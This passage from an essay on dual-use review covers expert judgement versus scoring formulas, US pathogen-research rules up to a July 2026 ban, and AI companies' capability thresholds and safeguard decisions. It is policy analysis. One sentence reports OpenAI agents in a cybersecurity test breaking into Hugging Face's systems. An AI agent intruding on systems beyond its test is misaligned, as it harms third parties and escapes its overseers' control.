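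Formulas with random weights did about as well as formulas that imitated the judges, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. The judges' sense of which facts mattered most therefore added little. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at and coding what they see, but bad at combining the results. In one study, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, recording separate features and rating the overall severity. The severity ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the separate features did predict survival.

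That study supports asking experts to rate harm dimensions separately and combining their ratings with a formula. However, its formula was fitted to survival times. A 1970s dispute in Denver over police bullets is closer to dual-use review, because nobody had outcome data for setting the weights. The police wanted bullets that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents feared worse injuries. Two researchers asked policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those effects. The researchers weighted the ratings equally because the policymakers could not agree on weights. They found a bullet that rated better than the standard one on both stopping power and risk of injury, and the city council accepted it.

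The method separated the dispute about values from the dispute about facts, which the H5N1 board never fully did. Denver was also lucky that one bullet was better than the old one in both respects. Dual-use reviewers often have no such option, so their decision depends on the weight they give each consideration.

### Noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between people who judge the same case. A noise audit measures this variation by giving several people identical files. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes an audit at an insurance company. About 50 underwriters, who set premiums, priced realistic cases of financial firms seeking insurance against fraud. The researchers took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their prices by the average.

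The median difference between two experts' prices was 55% of the pair's average, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For prices averaging $10,000, a typical pair would be $7,250 and $12,750. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median difference was 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%.

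The company discovered this without knowing the correct premiums, so such an audit suits dual-use review unusually well. The study in which iGEM reviewers independently rated the same student projects was in effect a noise audit.

A formula removes the noise that arises when people combine facts, but it keeps any noise in the facts themselves. Burgess could take a man's age from a file, whereas a harm score relies on experts' ratings, which are noisy too. Adding ratings together lets some of their errors cancel out. If four ratings on the same scale have independent errors of similar size, their average has half the typical error of one rating. A floor that depends on a single rating is exposed to that rating's full error.

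### The professor's broken leg

The best-known objection to the case for formulas comes from Meehl's own book. Suppose a table of past behaviour gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this would be right to ignore the table, because it has no entry for broken legs.

Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but wanted a record of how often they are right when they claim an exception. Recht quotes Meehl's conclusion that "always the actuary will have the final word". If the table always predicts a visit, it is right on 90 of 100 Fridays. An expert who correctly identifies five of the ten exceptions and otherwise follows the table is right on 95. If the same expert also wrongly claims ten exceptions, the total falls to 85. Studies of overrides try to count both the correct and the mistaken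 exceptions.

Dual-use review has many potential "broken legs", facts that a formula omits but that would justify overriding it. A reviewer may know that an alarming method fails outside one laboratory, or that a harmless-looking one supplies the step missing from another group's published work. A restriction floor lets reviewers add restrictions because of the second fact but not relax them because of the first. This is reasonable if wrongly judging work safe does much more harm than wrongly judging it dangerous. But the institution can't learn how good its experts are at spotting false alarms unless it records the exceptions they would have made.

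Meehl also limited the argument to questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones. Whether to publish or restrict a paper is a question with a short list of answers, but the botulinum paper raised the open-ended question of which part was dangerous and when it could be released.

### When to trust intuition

Kahneman and Klein began with opposite views of experts. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the situation has regular patterns that indicate what is likely to happen, and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those patterns.

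Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection before a blood test detected it, and they soon learned whether they were right. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and in one large study experts forecast no better than newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also cite a list of professions with poor performance that includes intelligence analysts. That is discouraging for dual-use review, because judging whether somebody will misuse a discovery resembles intelligence work more than nursing.

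A person can be skilled at one part of a job and not another. A virologist who has seen hundreds of experiments succeed or fail can probably judge whether a protocol will work, but has had no comparable practice at predicting what a terrorist would do with it. Other people cannot tell from the virologist's confidence which judgement is skilled, because people who lack skill in a task often feel as sure as those who have it.

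Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he infected the patients himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between. Similarly, if a dual-use committee approves nearly everything and never hears of any misuse, its members may conclude that their judgement is excellent even if it isn't.

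### Without outcomes

Recht argues that formulas beat experts in Meehl's comparison almost by definition, because the comparison is based on average accuracy. Suppose a group of cases look identical on paper and 30% of them end badly. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a bad ending counted as 1 and a good one as 0, so lower is better. Forecasting 30% for every case gives an average score of 0.21, while forecasting 10% or 50% gives 0.25. No single forecast scores better than the true rate. A formula that uses the rate from past cases will therefore do at least as well as an expert who sees the same facts, provided the future resembles the past.

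In dual-use review, nobody knows how often papers with a given harm score are misused. If a journal published 1,000 papers with the same high score and none led to an attack, the true rate of misuse could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that it was below 1 in 2,000, the cutoff in an earlier example, would take about 6,000 such papers with no misuse. Finding that many would take about 16 million submissions at the rate the Nature Publishing Group flagged papers between 2005 and 2008. Somebody would also have to notice every misuse and trace it to the right paper.

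Kahneman and Klein say a formula can replace a person only if its designers are confident that they have the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases, conditions that are unlikely to change soon, and enough benefit to justify the cost. Bank lending meets these conditions. Few borrowers default, but banks record every default. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms have made lending faster and fairer. Dual-use review lacks a measured outcome and has few similar cases, while new AI tools keep changing how easy an attack would be. The weights in a harm score therefore remain unproven, and the skill of the experts it would replace is unproven for much the same reasons.

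Consistency is the advantage of formulas most likely to carry over to dual-use review, but it does not guarantee accuracy. The average squared error of a set of ratings equals the square of their bias (the gap between their average and the truth) plus the square of their noise (their standard deviation). If a project's true severity is 3, and reviewers' ratings average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the error is 0.25 + 1, or 1.25. A rule that always gives 2.5 would reduce the error to 0.25, but one that always gives 1.5 would increase it to 2.25. An institution can measure the noise in its reviews, but it cannot measure the bias without knowing the true severity.

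Dawes thought a simple sum could still be useful where nobody can measure the outcome, as long as the designers know whether each factor raises or lowers it. An experiment in which people learned to estimate a value that depended on products of an ellipse's size, shape and shade gives some support for this even when factors interact. A plain sum of the three had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value, compared with 0.84 for the average person. But a sum can correlate well overall and still be far off in unusual cases, such as when one factor is high and the others are low, which are the cases people argue about in dual-use review. The true value in the experiment was *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, which is 12 when all three quantities are 2 and 0 when one is 6 and the others are 0, although the plain sum is 6 both times.

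They are also the cases for which designers add floors, and the research on formulas offers little guidance on them because it has mostly tested compensatory rules. A floor is mechanical in Meehl's sense, like an income limit for a tax credit, so it should share the advantage of treating identical ratings alike. But the finding that equal weights work well does not extend to floors. Small errors in weights tend to cancel out, and even if two formulas each double the weight of a different one of two unrelated factors, their totals correlate at 0.8. Moving a floor by one step, however, changes the outcome for every item at that level that the rest of the rule would have cleared.

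### Rubrics for AI judges

Developers of AI safety tests have recently begun to compare general instructions with detailed scoring guides, or rubrics, for AI models acting as judges. For *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SciHazard, wrote a separate rubric for each of 3,489 prompts that might draw a harmful answer. The rubrics list an average of 4.5 specific harms each, with exemptions for such things as refusals or general knowledge. An answer counts as unsafe if it contains any of the harms and no exemption applies, so the rule works much like a floor with a second condition.

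Three AI models then judged 236 answers that people had already labelled safe or unsafe.

| Instructions to the AI judge | Agreement with people | Kappa between AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| General safety instruction | 81–87% | 0.56–0.77 |
| Written policy for the category of harm | 83–87% | 0.53–0.80 |
| Rubric for the individual prompt | 89–95% | 0.83–0.86 |

The best AI judge went from 206 correct answers with the general instruction to 225 with the rubrics. That model had also written the rubrics, which may have helped it, but the other two judges also improved. This is good evidence that case-by-case rubrics make AI judges more consistent and bring them closer to people's opinions. But the category policies made little difference, and the anchors in a harm score resemble those policies more than they resemble the rubrics. To write a tailored rubric for a new discovery, someone must first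 understand how it could do harm.

A shared rubric does not ensure agreement either. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three AI judges applied written rubrics to about 280,000 answers from fifteen tests, some of general knowledge. All three agreed on only about 22% of the answers, and pairs of judges agreed on 36% to 53%. If every question had two possible verdicts, three judges tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time. Two of the judges were small models, which may be part of the reason. People and stronger AI judges agreed much more in *Chain of Risk* (2026), where they rated the severity of 80 examples under twenty principles and reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.74 on which were unsafe. Neither study had the same judges work without a rubric, so it is unclear how much the rubrics helped.

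Rewriting a rubric can also increase agreement without increasing accuracy. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an AI model clarify the parts of rubrics that five AI judges disagreed on most. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. A dual-use committee that refined its anchors until everyone gave the same ratings could similarly become more consistent without becoming more accurate, though the study did not test safety decisions.

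*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against rubrics. The researchers produced AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then gave 1,539 scores using rubrics and made 1,530 choices between pairs of answers. The choices recovered the intended order substantially better than the scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. The gain may have come from comparing two answers side by side rather than from working without a rubric. Dual-use reviewers could try the same approach by asking whether a new manuscript is more dangerous than the revised H5N1 papers, instead of whether it should score a 4.

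## Fixed prohibitions and expert panels in pathogen research policy

Since 2012, the US government has tried to control dangerous pathogen research with lists, then with expert panels, and most recently with a ban. All three have depended on judgement, but at different points in the process.

### The two boxes

A 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for dual use research of concern (DURC) in the research they funded, and the 2014 rules gave universities and other institutions a similar duty. Under both, a project needed review only if it used one of fifteen listed agents and could produce one of seven listed effects. Harvard University's *Determining Applicability of Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)*, a checklist based on the longer lists in a 2024 policy, presents this two-part test as two sets of boxes. A scientist must ask for an assessment only if they tick at least one box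 in each set.

Scientists can easily fill in the boxes for agents because they know which microbes they work with, but to fill in the boxes for effects they must forecast what the experiment might produce. A project with ticks in both groups went to a committee for review and was not automatically restricted.

Requiring projects to meet two conditions reduces the number of reviews. Suppose 20% of harmless projects use a listed agent and 10% could produce a listed effect. If the two conditions are unrelated, only 2% of harmless projects need a review. But the same multiplication applies to dangerous projects. If the agent list covers 80% of them and the effect list covers 90%, only 72% meet both conditions, and the other 28% are not reviewed. Requiring both conditions therefore misses more dangerous projects than requiring either one alone, just as a rule with several floors produces more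 false alarms than a rule with one.

The best-known gaps were in the agent list. It omitted mousepox and every coronavirus, so an experiment to make the SARS virus spread more easily needed no DURC review. Officials can add agents to a list, but policy seldom moves as fast as science, as Wolinetz (2024) told a US Senate committee.

The 2024 policy lengthened both lists. The agent list grew to cover all the pathogens and toxins that the government already regulated as "select agents", all microbes in the highest of four risk groups and most of those in the second highest. The effect list grew from seven effects to nine. The policy excluded some microbes by name, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, so an experiment that made tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a drug would have matched a listed effect but not a listed agent.

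### A panel for pandemic pathogens

In 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause on December 19, 2017 (Grens, *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens*). From then on, a federal review group reviewed each proposal that was likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

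The group worked from a definition rather than a list of microbes, and the definition covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), the committee that had reviewed the H5N1 papers, warned that this emphasis could cause reviewers to overlook research on other pathogens with pandemic potential. The board wanted reviewers to consider what an experiment might produce, whatever method the scientists used. It found the extra review generally appropriate but asked for clearer guidance so that agencies and institutions would apply it more consistently.

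In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replaced the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017 with a single policy. The earlier lists of agents and experiments became its first category, which was easy to check. The second category covered any pathogen that scientists could reasonably expect an experiment to turn into one "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" in people and likely to cause at least moderate disease. This category could include unlisted microbes, and applying it needed expert judgement.

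The new White House rules subjected more studies to special review but were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, was "cautiously optimistic" and thought officials meant to avoid discouraging necessary research. She added that success would depend on how officials interpreted the policy.

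They had little chance to do so. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order telling the science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than fourteen months. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

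### The projects suspended in 2025

The White House's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research". Its main definition, which the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) quotes, refers to making a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible. The order then listed seven outcomes that could bring a project under the definition if the project might have significant consequences for society. One was making an agent resistant to useful drugs, which need not make it more transmissible or more harmful to an untreated patient.

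In June 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would end funding for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of which concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 under the clause on drug resistance and detection. An NIH letter to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

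Treatment Action Group describes most of the tuberculosis projects as ordinary searches for genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Others were attempts to weaken it. A 2026 *Science* news report, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), also says that about half of the suspended studies concerned tuberculosis. It says some of the others concerned antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use the viruses.

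Most of these suspensions look like false alarms. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. However, an experiment that risked creating a strain resistant to all antibiotics would deserve a review. Treatment Action Group also campaigns for this research, so it is not a neutral judge of it.

The false alarms had different causes. An experiment that produces drug-resistant bacteria to find the genes responsible does confer resistance, so even a careful reader could place it under the resistance clause. That category is too broad, and more precise wording would help only if it also narrowed it. A project to weaken the bacterium, or one that uses no pathogen, is hard to fit under any reasonable reading of the order.

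NIH asked staff at its infectious-disease institute for projects that "could potentially" meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, according to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The staff found such projects, then judged which ones really met the definition and shortened the list. NIH called this judgement inappropriate, and Matthew Memoli, its principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The Washington Post found that Memoli's decision added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe, according to Treatment Action Group.

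If that figure and the count of 22 are both right, about ten tuberculosis projects would have stayed on the list after the staff shortened it. Expert judgement would therefore have prevented roughly half of the tuberculosis suspensions. The requirement of significant consequences might have prevented more, but the order set no threshold for significance, and NIH postponed the question until the new policy arrived. Strictly speaking, these errors did not come from a restriction floor, because a floor depends on a rating, and NIH had instead suspended everything that might qualify and set aside the only assessments anyone had made.

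A short pause can be a sensible precaution while experts sort dangerous projects from safe ones, but this one had lasted about sixteen months by mid-November 2026, more than a quarter of a five-year grant. The American Society for Microbiology had objected at the start, in its *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*, that the affected research was already under close scrutiny.

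### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement policy forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project belongs in this category if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful, including by creating mirror organisms;
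2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other protection, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Huxiu reports that they could in theory threaten all living things, but that some scientists consider a ban premature.

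The U.S. government describes the policy as a move from lists to a risk-based approach, and the policy no longer names agents. It now defines a biological agent as any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials or natural resources, which includes bread mould. In the earlier example, dropping the agent boxes would raise the share of harmless projects that need attention from 2% to 10%, unless the test of societal consequences excluded most of them.

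The policy also contains other restrictions, some of which leave much less to interpretation.

| Type of research | Federal funding | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| In a country of concern, or abroad by a listed institution or person | Prohibited | Whether the name is on the government's list |
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited | Whether the risk is "substantial" and the consequences "significant" |
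| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Possible after independent review | Whether the project can stay out of the prohibited category |
| Other foreign research that could pose a threat | Possible after a risk assessment | Whether the institution can provide adequate oversight |

The ban on work in countries of concern is a categorical floor. Once officials have published the list of countries, anyone can check whether a project falls under the ban, and scientific merit cannot exempt a project that does. Whether a project would recreate an extinct virus is also close to a yes-or-no question. The other six outcomes are matters of degree, because almost any mutation might change how a microbe behaves.

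For those outcomes, reviewers' decisions depend mainly on the second condition. The policy defines significant consequences as substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge of patients large enough to impair the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. It gives no minimum number of deaths, patients or dollars, and reviewers may add together smaller effects in different sectors. The policy does not define "substantial risk", but it defines having "the potential" for an outcome as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider more than trivial.

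According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution the research could make to drugs, vaccines or other countermeasures against the possible harm. Benefits can therefore help keep a project out of the banned category, but they cannot lift the ban once the project is in it. Under this wording, a reviewer could put a study of drug-resistant tuberculosis in that category because an untreatable strain would be a disaster, or leave it out because the disease spreads slowly and the results might lead to better drugs.

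Purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, stays outside the ban unless it involves a country or entity of concern. The policy would apply to a proposal to make such an agent in a laboratory. A group of agencies will monitor work that combines AI with biology, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

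### Judgement under threat of penalties

Before applying for federal money, scientists must state in writing whether their project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become so. If it might be, they and a committee of at least five people at their institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk follow. The agency then sends these to a single independent board, whose members must cover fields from molecular biology to ethics and law enforcement. A review should take no more than 90 days, or 30 if it is urgent.

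The board's central task is to make sure that the project does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Its members will have to weigh likelihoods, consequences and benefits much as the earlier panel did, but their answer determines whether the project is banned. The policy's definition of the required risk plan makes their job harder, because it says the plan must not allow for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which the policy itself allows after review.

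Scientists must stop work immediately if it may have entered the banned category, and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report an unexpected result of this kind, they or their institution can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. A laboratory that receives $1 million a year could therefore lose $5 million over five years because of an honest mistake about a vague definition. A 2% chance of that penalty is an expected loss of $100,000, which could deter a scientist from a harmless project near the boundary of the banned category.

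Under the same system, the board may each year audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declared their projects outside the policy's categories. If it audited 2,500 of 10,000 statements and disagreed with 25, it could estimate that scientists had wrongly cleared about 100 projects in all. The estimate would rest on the board's own judgement, not on later harm, but it would still be better evidence about wrongly cleared projects than journals and funders have had. The board must also report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details.

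The ban covers only federal funding, but institutions that receive it must also report privately funded work in these categories. According to the policy, stopping such work nationwide would require legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists a ban and independent federal review among the options for Congress.

### The reception

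Supporters wanted a prohibition that funding agencies could not avoid by arguing for exceptions. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, praises the policy for creating the first explicit ban. The 2014 funding pause had already barred some experiments, but only temporarily. Bhattacharya also argued in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be judging their own work. Past reviews rarely led to refusals, which gives this argument some support.

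However, an independent board would address the conflict of interest even without a ban. Its independence depends on who appoints it. The funding agencies will set up the board, and the president's office has the final say over their plans for carrying out the policy.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for stricter controls, gave the 2025 order cautious support, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the ways officials might apply the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Under the text, a lenient board could find that hardly any project has significant enough consequences, while a strict one could ban routine work on drug resistance. Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he agrees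 with the policy's aim.

Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 rules, thinks the new policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. That is not the policy's stated purpose, and it explicitly permits the development of essential medical products. But the penalties make a chilling effect likely even if nobody intends one. Gronvall also points out that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. This is a problem for a ban based on outcomes, which depends on such predictions, but not for a list of agents.

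### Guidance still to come

Vague wording in a policy matters less if agencies issue guidance explaining it. The policy gives two different deadlines for this guidance, 120 days in one section and 180 in another. These fall on November 17, 2026 and January 16, 2027, counting from the policy's date of July 20, 2026. The agencies also had 90 days to set up the independent board, until October 18, or October 26 if counted from the policy's release on July 28.

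NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on the day of the release, kept the flagged projects on hold until NIH set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules with entries up to November 16, 2026, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to watch for guidance. On November 13, NIH had issued guidance on a separate policy about screening DNA orders. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed a draft biosafety policy that would match oversight to risk but would not settle what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research.

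### Deciding what counts

In 2016, during the earlier US funding pause, NIH managers noticed that a proposal for coronavirus research linked to Wuhan might include banned experiments. The scientists planned, among other things, to insert fragments of bat coronaviruses into copies of the MERS virus and test whether the results could infect animals and human cells. An NIH committee had to decide whether this was gain-of-function research, and it let the experiments go ahead despite concerns, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, but its account is based on the agency's emails.

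In 2016 the committee kept a worrying project out of a banned category, and in 2025 an official put apparently harmless projects into another. Neither category had measurable criteria, so the people applying it had to judge how dangerous the work was, which a ban is supposed to make unnecessary. The 2026 policy gives that decision to a more independent group and attaches heavier penalties. Whether a tuberculosis project is banned will depend largely on who sits on the board until the guidance specifies how likely an outcome must be and how much harm is significant.

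## Capability thresholds for AI models and biological tools

AI companies write restriction floors for their own products. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in 2023, and at least ten other companies have followed. Each framework describes dangerous levels of capability and what the company must do once a model reaches one. The company also runs the tests and interprets the results.

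OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of danger and gives each of them two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
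| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model from theft and, for biology and cybersecurity, add safeguards against misuse before release | Add safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified the standard they must meet |

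OpenAI rates the three areas separately, so a model that is harmless in biology can still be rated High in cybersecurity. Each threshold is therefore a floor, but a narrower one than the journal's severity floor, which limited access to the whole manuscript. A model rated High for biology needs safeguards against biological misuse but can still answer questions about tax law.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic summarizes the first, CB-1, as the ability to "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom almost anyone would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats several of its recent models as having reached CB-1 and puts biological safeguards on the versions it sells to the public.

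If no threshold describes a danger, no mandatory restriction floor applies to it. OpenAI tracks an area only if severe harm is plausible, measurable, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it dropped persuasion from its framework because the risk did not meet these criteria. Most companies also promise little or nothing about searching for unknown risks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

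### Deciding that a model has crossed

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker might do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

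A high score does not trigger the floor by itself. The decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, weighs that evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

The advisory group must also judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The floor requires safeguards but does not specify how restrictive they must be, so a company can rate a model as extremely dangerous and still release it widely.

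Vague wording leaves further room for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the High threshold for biology could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic technical training, that could mean 100 potential attackers or a million. A company could state a number, as Righetti does in proposing a threshold of an additional 10% of science graduates able to make a virus.

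### Anthropic's verdicts on biology

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The planned safeguards included vetting some users, filtering questions and answers in real time, and restricting access to the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy to steal the model.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports tests of how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Other tests covered virology, general knowledge of bioweapons and the screening of DNA orders, and experts also probed the model directly. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release with ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so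 doubt was enough to trigger the floor.

A year later, Anthropic was again unsure but made the opposite decision. In June 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, although it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out a crossing will add them, while a company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not will not. The same test results can thus lead to opposite decisions, so the choice of rule may matter as much as the wording of the threshold. For Mythos 5, the choice may have made little practical difference, because Anthropic already restricted both that model and its public version, Fable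 5.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next model, Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". An independent assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Anthropic relied mostly on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, to judge whether the model showed expert-level ideas and strategic sense. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a quarter of all qualified experts would have found the model's help dangerous, a random sample of three would miss all of those experts 42% of the time.

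The reviewers also suspect that one automated test underestimated the model's ability. People had two to three hours to design RNA sequences, while the model had about $50 of computing, and the reviewers estimate that this gave people 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Anthropic let outsiders examine a nearly final version for other dangers, such as what the model might do on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of the biology evidence. Such an assessment would have been especially useful because so much depended on the company's own judgement.

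In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic's experience supports that doubt. The first version of its policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale carried a model past a threshold. In October 2024 the company admitted that it could not predict such margins with confidence, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It thought this posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly with scale, a condition that a sudden jump would not meet.

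### OpenAI's first Critical rating

The clearest recent jump in capability was in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses of the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

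OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) describes how the company confirmed its suspicions about Astra's ability to exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

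These results are alarming, but it isn't obvious that a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge whether they were representative enough, and it took the more cautious view that they were.

Later evidence supports that choice. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to attack. The institute still thinks the results support a Critical rating for both models. OpenAI's tests detected the jump before release, but only after the company had the model.

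It is less clear whether OpenAI obeyed its own floor. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified what the safeguards must achieve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the company's latest models. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer but continued smaller ones. It restarted a large run on August 28, announced the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

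OpenAI can argue that it had specified the safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating, so the halt no longer applied. But it announced the rating on the same day as the aims of the safeguards and its conclusion that they were sufficient, so outsiders had little chance to examine the standard before the company applied it.

OpenAI cites both Astra's test results and a security incident as reasons for the pause. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident. Because the pause had more than one cause, it is hard to tell how much the threshold alone achieved.

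### What the safeguards cost and catch

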